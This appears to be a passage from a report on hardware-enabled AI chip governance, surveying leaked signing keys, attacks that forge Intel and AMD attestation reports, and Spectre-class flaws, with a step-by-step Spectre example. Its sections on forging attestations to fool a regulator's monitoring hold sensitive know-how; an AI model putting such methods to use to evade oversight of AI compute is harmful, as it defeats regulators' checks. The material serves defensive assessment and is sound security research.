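RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the company had withheld details to avoid showing the hackers how to mount further attacks. The secrecy also made it harder for customers to judge their risk. On 2 June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin (ITPro, *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*, 2011).

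Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* explains that nobody can change the seed in a token. Schneier had warned in March, in *RSA Security, Inc Hacked*, that the tokens had no upgrade path and RSA would have to replace them if the system was compromised. About 40 million tokens were in use, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. RSA offered new tokens mainly to companies protecting intellectual property and corporate networks, though Coviello said it was ready to replace them for "virtually every customer".

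RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66 million replacing tokens and monitoring transactions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*. That is about $1.65 for every token in use. The cost was this low partly because an employer can hand out new tokens at the office. Replacing a security chip soldered into a car would cost far more.

A manufacturer that deletes device secrets after delivery can no longer lose them, but it also can't help a customer who loses their own copy. Any shared secret, such as a seed, carries one of these risks.

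### Signing keys in ordinary files

Firmware signing keys have leaked too. Intel Boot Guard, a feature of many PC processors, checks a computer's firmware using a key whose fingerprint the PC maker has fused into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, who work for the firmware security company Binarly, describe three leaks of the private keys:

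| Manufacturer | How the keys got out | Boot Guard keys | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, 2022 | Someone posted 6 GB of firmware files on GitHub, a public site for sharing code | 5 | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel (including those affected by one other leaked key) |
| MSI, 2023 | A ransomware gang published 1.5 TB of stolen files | 4 | 116 MSI devices |
| Clevo, 2025 | A firmware update package contained them | 2 | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

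No one had to break in to get Clevo's keys, because anyone who downloaded the package could find them inside one of its programs and, unencrypted, in some of its files. The keys were also in Gigabyte's products, so a buyer who had inspected only Gigabyte's own security would have missed the problem. If these keys had existed only inside hardware security modules, they could not have ended up in a source-code archive or an update.

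Binarly then searched its firmware collection for the leaked keys by release date. Their use peaked around 2023, but some firmware released in 2025 still relied on them, even excluding the Clevo keys. The keys remain in use because of the fused fingerprint, which Matrosov and Pagani wrote in their May report "cannot be easily updated" and said in their October slides cannot be changed at all. MSI therefore has to keep signing genuine updates for affected machines with keys that anyone can download. An attacker still needs a way to write to a machine's firmware memory, but Boot Guard will accept what they put there.

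### PKfail

Secure Boot is the part of a PC's firmware that checks the operating system's signature before starting it. It keeps lists of permitted and forbidden software, and whoever holds a private key called the Platform Key can change both. The PC maker is supposed to create this key in a hardware security module, according to *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws.

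Most PC makers build on firmware from a few suppliers, including American Megatrends (AMI). AMI included a test key in its sample code and expected its customers to replace it. The key's certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Many customers shipped the test key anyway, and no automatic check stopped them.

Binarly discovered the problem in 2024 when its researchers noticed that name while adding a feature to their scanning software. They extracted the Platform Keys from 80,000 firmware images, covering more than ten years and every major PC maker. They then looked for telltale names and for keys shared by unrelated companies' products, and found 22 untrusted keys. More than 10% of the images used one of these keys, as did 8% of the images from the most recent four years. The earliest affected image dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024.

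At least one of the private keys became public. An employee of a contract manufacturer is thought to have posted it on GitHub in an encrypted file with a four-character password. *PKfail*, by Matrosov and Pagani, reports that it was available there from January until June 2023. By then the Internet Archive had a copy of the repository. The risk is harder to judge for the other keys because AMI and other suppliers had shared test keys with business partners, and nobody has published a count of the copies.

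Binarly also set up a website where anyone could upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reports untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 uploads, or 7.8%. The paper gives 8.5% because it divides by the 9,304 clean images instead of all uploads. By October 2025 the count was 1,380 of 13,125, or 10.5%, so about 19% of the newer uploads had untrusted keys. People who already suspect their machines are probably more likely to upload, so none of these figures is a good estimate for all PCs. The uploads do show how widely the keys had spread, as they included firmware from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

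PC makers had less excuse for letting the problem last 12 years because a public vulnerability record had described it in 2016. Phoenix Technologies, another firmware supplier, told CERT/CC that at least one customer of every independent supplier had at some time failed to replace the test keys. The practice almost stopped after Binarly's announcement, and the company found hardly any affected firmware released in 2025.

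Owners could also repair existing machines, because software can replace a Platform Key, and Microsoft and its partners published a tool to do this. A test key fused into a chip would be much worse. Binarly suspects that some Supermicro servers have one. These servers start with code signed with another "DO NOT TRUST" key. Supermicro rejected the finding and says it protects that key as carefully as its production keys.

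### Retiring an old key

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and links to China, used a Microsoft signing key to read other people's email. The key signed login tokens, which mail servers use to identify who has logged in. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. But Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, and had stopped after a replacement caused an outage.

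The key was for consumer accounts, but a software fault made business and government mail servers accept it too. The group got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. Staff at the State Department spotted strange activity in their mail logs and told Microsoft. Microsoft never established how the group had obtained the key. It first suggested the key had leaked in a crash report, then admitted it had found no crash report containing the key.

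Erasing Microsoft's copies of the key in 2021 would not have removed a copy that a thief already had, so Microsoft also needed to revoke the key. It could do that on its own servers, but the authority for the example fleet would have to reach a billion devices in other people's hands to revoke a key.

### Judging a manufacturer

Someone deciding whether to trust a manufacturer with a shared root of trust could proceed as follows:

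1. Count the copies. The manufacturer should list every key, including test keys, with the location of each copy and the people who can reach it. Backups and contractors' copies count. The assessor should then buy devices from ordinary shops, compare their fused fingerprints with the one recorded at the key ceremony, and search the firmware packages for private keys. Having fewer keys makes this easier, but each one then exposes more devices. Since 2021, Binarly has found 178 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and only three in HP's.

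2. Ask who can sign alone. The answer should include software that requests signatures automatically and administrators who can change the approval rules. For licences, some automatic signing may be unavoidable, and the assessor should check what limits the module enforces. For updates and shutdown commands, nobody should be able to sign alone.

3. Ask how a theft would be noticed. The manufacturer can compare the number of signatures its module has made with the number it meant to make. This catches an intruder who misuses the module, but not a thief with a copy of the key, who can sign anywhere. Catching the thief requires devices to report which licences they have accepted, so that someone can look for any the authority never issued. A good test is to plant an unrecorded licence and time the response. Outside help matters too. RSA told Congress that it had caught its intruders in the act,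 but cited a Verizon study in which 86% of victims learned of a breach from someone else.

4. Demand a rehearsed replacement. The manufacturer should take ordinary devices, including some that have been switched off for a year, and make them accept a new key and reject the old one while the assessor watches. It should also show that its servers can handle the whole fleet at once, which Estonia's could not when 760,000 cards needed updates. Estonia's newest cards come from Thales, which has since bought Gemalto, and officials say that their security technology can be upgraded without replacing the card, according to Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia*. An assessor should ask to see such an upgrade done. If the only key is fused and has no spare, the manufacturer should fail the assessment however well it guards that key.

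## Checking attestations: Intel SGX and AMD's security processor

Suppose a regulator asks an AI company which software its chips are running. The company sends an attestation, with a valid signature, that a certain chip is running the approved monitoring software. The regulator can trust the attestation only if nobody has copied the attestation key out of the chip and nobody can make the chip sign something false. Researchers have repeatedly done both on Intel and AMD server processors.

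### Intel's chain of signatures

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run a small program in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and closes to everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) do the same for a whole virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud companies rent out. Both rely on the same chain:

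1. Intel fuses secrets into each chip at the factory.
2. An Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, combines those secrets with the version numbers of the chip's internal software to calculate a private key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel issues a certificate for the matching public key.
3. A second Intel program, the Quoting Enclave, creates an attestation key, and the first enclave signs it with the PCK.
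4. When the monitoring software asks for a report, the Quoting Enclave signs that software's fingerprint with the attestation key.
5. The regulator follows the signatures back from the report to the attestation key, then to the PCK and finally to Intel's root certificate.

The regulator also downloads Intel's lists of revoked certificates and current version numbers. A machine that passes every check gets the status "UpToDate".

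The PCK is more valuable to a thief than the attestation key, because anyone who holds the PCK can approve any number of new attestation keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that SGX and TDX both depend on the same provisioning enclave.

### AMD's chain of signatures

AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. A small separate processor inside the chip, the AMD Secure Processor (formerly the Platform Security Processor), checks the firmware at start-up and signs attestation reports. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, AMD keeps its top key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key.

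In AMD's earlier design, each chip had one fixed attestation key. An owner could install old, faulty firmware, use the fault to extract the key, and then sign reports stating that the chip had the newest firmware. AMD now gives every firmware version its own key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the chip derives these keys from a 256-bit secret *R* in its fuses. In slightly simplified form, firmware version *v* receives the value

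*k*(*v*) = H^(255 − *v*)(*R*)

where H is a function that anyone can calculate but nobody can reverse, and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. Version 10 receives *R* after 245 rounds and version 12 receives it after 243. Version 12 can calculate version 10's value by applying H twice more, but version 10 cannot go the other way. A thief who breaks version 10 therefore still cannot sign as version 12.

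This works only as long as *R* stays secret. Anyone who learns *R* can calculate the key for every version, including versions AMD has not written yet.

### SGX before 2025

In 2018, researchers extracted SGX attestation keys with Foreshadow, an attack that exploits speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it knows whether the work is needed. To protect users' privacy, Intel then used group signatures, which showed that a report came from a genuine SGX chip but not which one. A verifier who suspected a key had been stolen therefore could not identify the chip behind a report, so one broken chip cast doubt on reports from all of them.

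Intel responded with new microcode (the processor's own lowest-level software) and new attestation keys. In 2020 another attack, SGAxe, extracted attestation keys from a machine with Intel's latest fixes at the time, and Intel had to repeat the repair.

### Attacks on the memory modules

A server's memory is on separate modules that anyone with physical access can unplug. SGX and TDX encrypt the data they store there, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the traffic between the processor and the modules can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it.

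The original SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel accepted it on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The server version also stopped checking whether anyone had altered the memory or restored old contents.

Since October 2025, researchers have published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and its slot:

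| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the board does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Reads traffic | Stolen SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects traffic | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads traffic | A stolen Intel PCK |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Discards data on its way to memory | False TDX reports with genuine signatures |

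The costs of the first two come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, and some companies had dismissed the threat because of that price. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

In TEE.fail, the researchers watched the memory traffic while Intel's provisioning enclave made a single signature. The enclave looks up values in a table as it signs, and the repeated ciphertexts showed which values it was using. From these the researchers worked out the signature's fresh secret number, which, as in EUCLEAK, gave them the private key, in this case the PCK. With that key they could sign SGX or TDX reports for any computer, including one with no protection. The machine they attacked was fully updated and had the status UpToDate.

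The researchers also attacked AMD's newest servers and extracted an application's signing key from a protected virtual machine. Losing this key is serious for the application's owner, but it is not the key used to sign AMD's attestations.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without stealing a key. It exploits the fact that the processor can check whether memory is encrypted but not whether it is current. If the board discards a piece of data on its way to memory, the processor later reads the old contents and carries on. On a TDX server, the researchers used this to start their own virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its recorded fingerprint with that of an approved program. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing the false fingerprint.

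Newer Intel servers have a stronger mode that checks whether anyone has tampered with memory. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It also stops a DDRop attacker from interfering with other customers' virtual machines. But attackers can still forge the attestation report of a machine they started themselves, which is what a company hiding something from a regulator would want to do.

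### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

An AI chip normally works alongside a server processor, and a customer who wants to keep data private has to check both. Because of this arrangement, TEE.fail affected Nvidia's attestation without requiring a key stolen from an Nvidia chip. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel processor's report and presented it with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. The checking software accepted the pair, although the AI workload was running without any protection.

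Many of the governance proposals rely on attestation reports. A company could keep one untampered AI chip running approved software and submit that chip's reports as if they came from another machine. To prevent this, the verifier needs proof that the AI chip and the server processor are in the same machine, and that proof must not depend on a processor whose keys the owner can steal.

A related problem affects the connection between the verifier and the chip. In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported that an attacker can silently divert a connection from an attested server to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to the connection that carries it, and none prevented the diversion. The protocol checks which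 software is running but not where the server is. Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp data, was one of the affected systems.

### Flaws in AMD's security processor

AMD's security processor checks the signature on its firmware before running it. In 2021 Buhren, Jacob and two colleagues disturbed the chip's supply voltage during this check, and the processor accepted firmware that AMD had never signed. They gave their firmware the highest possible version number, so the chip gave the firmware the secret used to derive the keys for every version. Shen and Qin report that the attack worked on three generations of AMD processors.

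In 2023, three of the same researchers and a new colleague published faulTPM, which used similar methods on consumer PCs. Many of these PCs have no separate TPM chip, and the security processor does the TPM's job in software, so breaking that processor also exposes the TPM's secrets. Both attacks required someone to open the computer.

EntrySign, which Google's researchers disclosed in 2025, required no physical access. AMD signs a short fingerprint of each microcode update, and the processor checks the signature. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, AMD had calculated the fingerprint with an insecure method. The method depended on a secret key, but AMD had copied the key from a worked example in a NIST publication and put the same one in every chip. An attacker could write malicious microcode with the same fingerprint as a genuine update, and the processor would accept it with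 the genuine update's signature.

An attacker needed administrator rights on the machine, which its owner always has. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) warns that malicious microcode could change how the processor carries out ordinary instructions, so the danger went beyond attestation.

Researchers found several more flaws in 2026. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes one that lets attackers take control of protected virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors. In April a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack that interfered with the connections inside the chip during start-up. It could forge attestation reports and succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware.

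*Mior* (2026) exploits the same connections differently. At start-up, the security processor fills in a table recording which virtual machine owns each part of memory. Mior diverts this data to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks still pass, but the real table is never ready, and the attacker can then read protected memory or forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers Skyfall, which exposes data without forging reports.

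Shen and Qin's attack goes deepest because it reveals *R* using software alone. They demonstrated it on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. They exploited a weakness in old firmware to run their own code on the security processor, then used that code to work out *R*. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the secret, but software could still write to them, and the effects of writing revealed the secret. AMD had also designed error checks that would have hindered the attack, but they were switched off on the chips.

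AMD had fixed the first weakness in 2021. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls it a legacy attack that isn't possible on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the second weakness, AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on the first weakness.

That reply doesn't account for owners reinstalling firmware from before the fix, which they can do because the unchangeable boot code in a Milan chip accepts old versions. The owner can then extract *R* and put the new firmware back. With *R*, the owner can sign a report for any version. AMD created separate keys for each version to stop owners from using old firmware to forge new reports.

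### How one stolen key affects the whole scheme

Each of these chips has its own secrets, but one stolen key can still harm the whole scheme, because nobody can tell forged reports signed with it from genuine ones until the regulator identifies and revokes the key.

Suppose 1,000 companies must submit reports, ten of them intend to break the rules, and five of those ten forge their reports with a key stolen from their own hardware. The regulator rejects the reports from the other five rule-breakers and accepts the remaining 995. About 99.5% of the accepted reports are honest, but the regulator has missed half of the companies that the scheme exists to catch.

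The regulator can limit the use of a stolen key by keeping a register of chips and expecting exactly one report from each. Someone with the key can then forge reports only for the chip it came from. Duplicate reports would expose the theft, but a careful owner can avoid them by sending only the forged one.

With a register, the owner therefore has to extract a key from every machine, but this may not take long with cheap equipment. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. At that rate, 10,000 servers would take 500 hours, or about three months of one technician's working time. The real figure would be higher, since someone has to open the servers and fit the interposer board. Even so, the estimate weakens Ansari's argument that nobody would probe thousands of chips one by one. It applies to server processors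 with removable memory. An interposer would be much harder to fit to Nvidia's H100, which has its memory inside the same package as the processor.

A register would reduce privacy on phones and home computers. Intel's old group signatures hid which chip had signed a report so that services could not use attestations to track people. A register that detects stolen keys has to remove that protection.

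Breaching one machine can also expose others if they share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain system worth about $57 million, gave every machine that passed attestation the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. In a governance scheme, the authority should never send a chip a secret whose leak would endanger other chips, however convincing the chip's attestation is.

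DDRop and Mior are harder to detect than a stolen key because the attacker can make the genuine chip sign the false report. The key never leaves the chip, so no duplicates appear. The regulator could revoke that key, but would first need some other evidence that the report was false.

### When the owner is the attacker

Intel and AMD both say they do not promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on that later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

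This answer is fair for the use they have in mind. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mostly worries about intruders breaking in over the internet, and the cloud company's locks and guards keep strangers away from the memory modules. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways around this security, such as a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery, or a government order, all of which take some effort or luck.

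A company that wants to deceive its regulator already has the hardware in its own building, as it would for EUCLEAK. It also controls the operating system, which TEE.fail requires. By excluding physical attacks, the chipmakers therefore exclude the main threat to hardware-enabled governance.

Some blockchain networks have already made this mistake by letting anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, and relying on SGX or TDX to stop the machine's owner from cheating. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, handles millions of dollars a month this way. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could see other users' transactions and profit by trading ahead of them undetected.

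Since then, several of these networks have begun to accept only processors in known, secure buildings. Intel similarly advises anyone who relies on a report to find out who has physical control of the machine. A regulator could follow this advice by keeping a list of chips in inspected data centres, but it would then rely on the inspectors and guards as much as on the chips. That might work for a few hundred buildings, but not for a billion ordinary devices.

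Occasional inspections may not be enough even in a data centre. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop board is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, so an owner could remove it before a scheduled visit. Inspectors would have to arrive unannounced or seal the servers in tamper-evident cases.

Chipmakers could protect against more attacks than they officially promise to. In December 2025 AMD released firmware to counter a physical attack on its security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the attack falls outside the protection AMD promises. A governance authority could require in its purchase contracts that chips resist attacks by their owners, and would probably have to pay for it.

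### Recovering from a breach

When an update can fix the flaw, the maker can restore trust in six steps:

1. It writes new firmware or microcode and raises the security version number.
2. Owners install the update and restart their machines.
3. Each chip derives a new key from its fused secret and the new version number. A thief who has only the old key cannot calculate the new one.
4. The maker issues certificates for the new keys.
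5. Verifiers stop accepting reports from older versions.
6. The maker adds any individual keys known to be stolen to its revocation list.

The fifth step is essential because an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to update. AMD followed this pattern when it fixed EntrySign. It issued new microcode for every affected machine and new SEV firmware for some, and a customer can check in the attestation report that the fix is active.

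Even a successful repair takes months. The Hacker News reported that AMD dated its basic fix for Mior 12 August 2026 but planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in December. Server makers then have to adapt it to their products, and owners have to install it. Until they do, a regulator must either accept reports that may be false or reject honest companies that have no update to install. Rejecting them is a forced revocation, and if the chips need a valid attestation to get a licence, it would also stop the chips from working.

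Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so an owner with an interposer could extract a replacement PCK as easily as the original. Intel and AMD released software against BadRAM, a related memory attack from 2024, but the researchers behind BadRAM got around it with Battering RAM. A lasting repair would need new processors with memory encryption that hides repeated values and detects old data.

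This method cannot repair Milan's flaw, because every new key would come from the same *R*. The maker could put a chip on the revocation list if it knew that someone had extracted the chip's secret, but the extraction can take place in the owner's building without anyone else knowing. Shen and Qin recommend blocking writes to the secret fuses and turning on the error checks, which would protect future chips but would not help where someone has already copied the secret.

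A regulator who finds such a flaw can revoke the whole generation of chips or treat each report as no more reliable than the owner's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, warns that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced. It also proposes checks that don't rely on the chip's own attestation, such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers and devices that record traffic between chips. Some of these devices could be added to existing data centres, but they too need more development before they could withstand a determined state.

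## Testing for flaws shared by whole processor families

A regulator who has to revoke a whole generation of AMD chips can buy from another company, unless that company's chips have the same flaw. In January 2018, researchers announced two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that came from a technique for speeding up processors that nearly every large chipmaker had adopted. Spectre affected Intel and AMD processors and Arm-based phone chips, so switching between these suppliers would not have avoided it.

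### How a discarded guess leaks a secret

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value to arrive from memory. In speculative execution, it uses that time to guess which instructions will come next and start running them. If the guess was right, it keeps the results; otherwise it discards them and goes back to the point where it guessed.

But anything the processor fetched while following the wrong guess stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program can tell whether something is in the cache by timing how long it takes to read.

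Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, give an example that looks safe. With simpler names, it reads:

```
if (x < size)
    y = table[list[x] * 256];
```

The program receives a number *x* from an outsider and checks that the list has an entry *x*. It then uses that entry to choose a position in a table. Suppose the list has 16 entries and a secret byte with the value 75 lies somewhere beyond its end.

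1. The attacker sends values of *x* from 0 to 15 until the processor expects the check to pass.
2. The attacker clears *size* and the table from the cache, then sends an *x* that points to the secret.
3. While waiting for *size*, the processor assumes the check will pass. It reads the secret, multiplies 75 by 256 and fetches entry 19,200 of the table.
4. *size* arrives and the check fails. The processor discards its work, but entry 19,200 stays in the cache.
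5. The attacker times reads of entries 0, 256, 512 and so on. Only entry 19,200 comes back quickly, and 19,200 divided by 256 is 75.

The program contains no mistake. If the processor ran the instructions strictly in order, it would never read past the end of the list.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Ordinary programs may not read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. To save time, operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's range of addresses and relied on the processor to block access. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that Intel processors fetched the protected value slightly before they blocked access. In between, an attacker's program could use the value to load a cache entry that would reveal it.

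The kernel's addresses usually covered most or all of the machine's memory, so Meltdown exposed other programs' data too. Lipp and colleagues used it to recover passwords saved in Firefox. The attack worked on Linux, Windows 10 and servers rented from Amazon. It read up to 503 KB a second, or 123 KB on processors without a particular Intel feature. The researchers believed it affected Intel designs going back to at least 2010. They could not make it work on AMD or Arm processors, but thought a faster version might succeed.

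Spectre makes another program, the victim, leak memory that the victim is allowed to read. The list example is one form of the attack, and the other is now known as Spectre v2. In Spectre v2, the attacker trains the part of the processor that predicts where a program will jump next. On the processors that Kocher and colleagues tested, training by one program also affected predictions for other programs, so the attacker could briefly send the victim to a piece of code that leaked the victim's memory.

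Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on several Intel generations, on AMD's Ryzen and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips. Their unoptimised test program read about 10 KB of memory a second. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the browser running it.

At these speeds, copying 8 GB of memory would take about four and a half hours with Meltdown and more than nine days with Spectre. But a private key for P-384, the curve Estonia switched to, is only 48 bytes long, so an attacker who knew where it was could read it through Spectre in about five milliseconds.

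### Why a second supplier did not help

ROCA was a mistake in one company's code, and chips from other makers didn't have it. The processors vulnerable to Spectre met their specifications, since a wrong guess about which instructions to run next never changed a program's results. Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed such guesses didn't affect security. Running instructions out of order goes back to an algorithm from 1967, and any company competing on speed had good reason to use the technique.

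Splitting the example fleet equally among four designs limits a flaw like ROCA to a quarter of the devices. But if all four designs predict jumps in similar ways, a flaw like Spectre can expose all billion devices, although the attacker must adapt the attack to each victim program. This is a common-mode failure even though the four chips share no parts, code or keys.

A second supplier still had some value. If an organisation had both Intel and AMD machines, the AMD ones would not have been vulnerable to Meltdown, at least in the form Lipp and colleagues published.

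The defences also shared a flaw. Intel and Arm each added hardware to keep a program's jump predictions away from the kernel. *Branch History Injection* (2022) found that neither design separated the history of recent jumps, which the processor also uses to make predictions, so an attacker could still influence the kernel through that history.

### Seven months of secrecy

Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, discovered Meltdown independently of Lipp and colleagues. His team's work partly overlapped with the Spectre paper. Project Zero told the chipmakers about the first of the flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018.

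Many organisations had to know about the flaws before publication, because no single company could repair them. One team, Kocher and colleagues, contacted Intel, AMD, Arm, Qualcomm, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, among others. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed their hurried changes to the kernel. After press reports on 2 January, the researchers published on 3 January, six days earlier than planned.

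A fix for Meltdown already existed, partly by luck, because researchers had written a Linux patch called KAISER to stop a much weaker attack. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that KAISER removes nearly all of the kernel from each program's range of addresses, which leaves Meltdown almost nothing to read. The developers of Windows, Linux and Apple's desktop system prepared their own versions during the months when Meltdown was kept secret.

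KAISER does not stop Spectre. The defences against Spectre v2 included new microcode, and Intel's first version made some computers restart unexpectedly. On 22 January Intel advised customers to stop installing it. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* calls the whole effort "more of a fiasco than a success" and reports that some computers stopped working altogether.

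An authority that governs chips from many makers should expect the same difficulties. It would have to tell every company needed for the repair about a flaw, and any of them could leak or exploit it before it is fixed. Even seven months may be too short to produce an update that works on every machine.

### New variants up to November 2026

The early repairs did not end the problem. Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019), in *Fallout*, used a different internal store to read data that the kernel had just written. Other researchers kept breaking the defences against Spectre v2. On AMD processors, according to Trujillo and Yan in *TONTOU*, Retbleed broke the first main defence, Inception broke its replacement, and their own attack, interrupt injection, gets around the next one. *SpecIBT* (2026) attributes such failures to implementation mistakes, bad trade-offs between security and speed, and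 overly optimistic assumptions.

| Flaw | Affected processors | Repair and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | All Intel processors since 2018 | Microcode, up to 2.7% slower on one generation; software alternatives, 1.6% to 8.3% |
| VMScape, September 2025 | AMD Zen 1 to 5 and Intel Coffee Lake | Clearing predictions at selected moments; minimal cost in common uses |
| Interrupt injection, August 2026 | Intel and AMD, with a complete attack only on AMD Zen 2 | Operating-system patch for AMD; Intel considers none necessary |
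| Branch Target Reuse, September 2026 | Intel, AMD and Arm | Operating-system patches; clearing all predictions would probably work but slows the machine |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks, extended in November 2026 | AMD Zen 5, as well as earlier generations | Firmware and operating-system updates; possible slowdown |

ETH Zurich, whose researchers found Branch Privilege Injection, gives the range of affected chips. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* quotes the team's measurements of performance overhead. The VMScape entry comes from Semiconductor Engineering (2025).

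Interrupt injection exploits an assumption that Intel's and AMD's defences share. Both clear or isolate the processor's predictions before the kernel uses them, but there is always a gap between that step and the use. Any program can set a timer that makes the processor pause and run a short routine. If the timer goes off during the gap, the routine can fill the predictions with values that help the attacker. On AMD the gap is only two instructions wide, usually tens of nanoseconds, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. The researchers got the timer to go off within it by slowing the processor down at that point.

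Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* reports that researchers tested an attack on two Intel and two AMD processor generations. On AMD's Zen 2, with the default defences on, the attack read 5.47 bytes a second and found the file containing the administrator's scrambled password in five of ten attempts. AMD issued a patch. Intel paid the researchers a reward but did not consider a repair necessary, and Arm said it does not "actively protect against" this type of leak. An authority whose devices used all three makers' chips would therefore have to decide for itself whether to demand a repair.

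Branch Target Reuse leaks data faster, at up to 5.7 KB a second on recent Intel processors. It affects software that generates code while running, such as web browsers. When this software replaces the code at an address, the processor may still make predictions based on the old code. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that language runtimes and the operating system's kernel are also targets.

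The November announcement shows the risk of relying on a maker's list of unaffected products. AMD had said that Zen 5 was not vulnerable to two of the scheduler flaws disclosed in July 2025. Sixteen months later it reversed that statement and added a third flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Neither AMD nor Google reported any attacks using the three flaws. Most of the evidence about this family of flaws comes from laboratories, but attacks could go unnoticed because a program that only reads the cache leaves little for an investigator to find.

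Most individual repairs add little performance overhead, but the combined overhead can be large. On AMD's Zen 4, the defences together add 33.4% on average across server workloads, and 114.1% on LEBench, a test consisting mostly of requests to the operating system.

### Using a separate security chip

These flaws threaten a governance scheme most directly when a device keeps its secrets on the same processor that runs everyone's programs. Foreshadow obtained Intel's attestation keys from such a processor. *CCX* (2026), a design for running SGX programs on Arm processors, warns that most modern hardware countermeasures "have proven insufficient over time" on both Intel and Arm.

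Designers can protect keys well by putting the root of trust in a small separate chip that has its own processor and memory and runs no outside code. Meltdown and Spectre require the attacker's code to run on the processor they target, and Kocher and colleagues saw no sign that training one CPU affected another. According to The Hacker News (2026), the risk from interrupt injection is also on shared systems. A chip that checks one licence a week doesn't need to be fast either, so its designer can leave out speculative execution. It can still have other flaws, such as ROCA and EUCLEAK in Infineon's chips.

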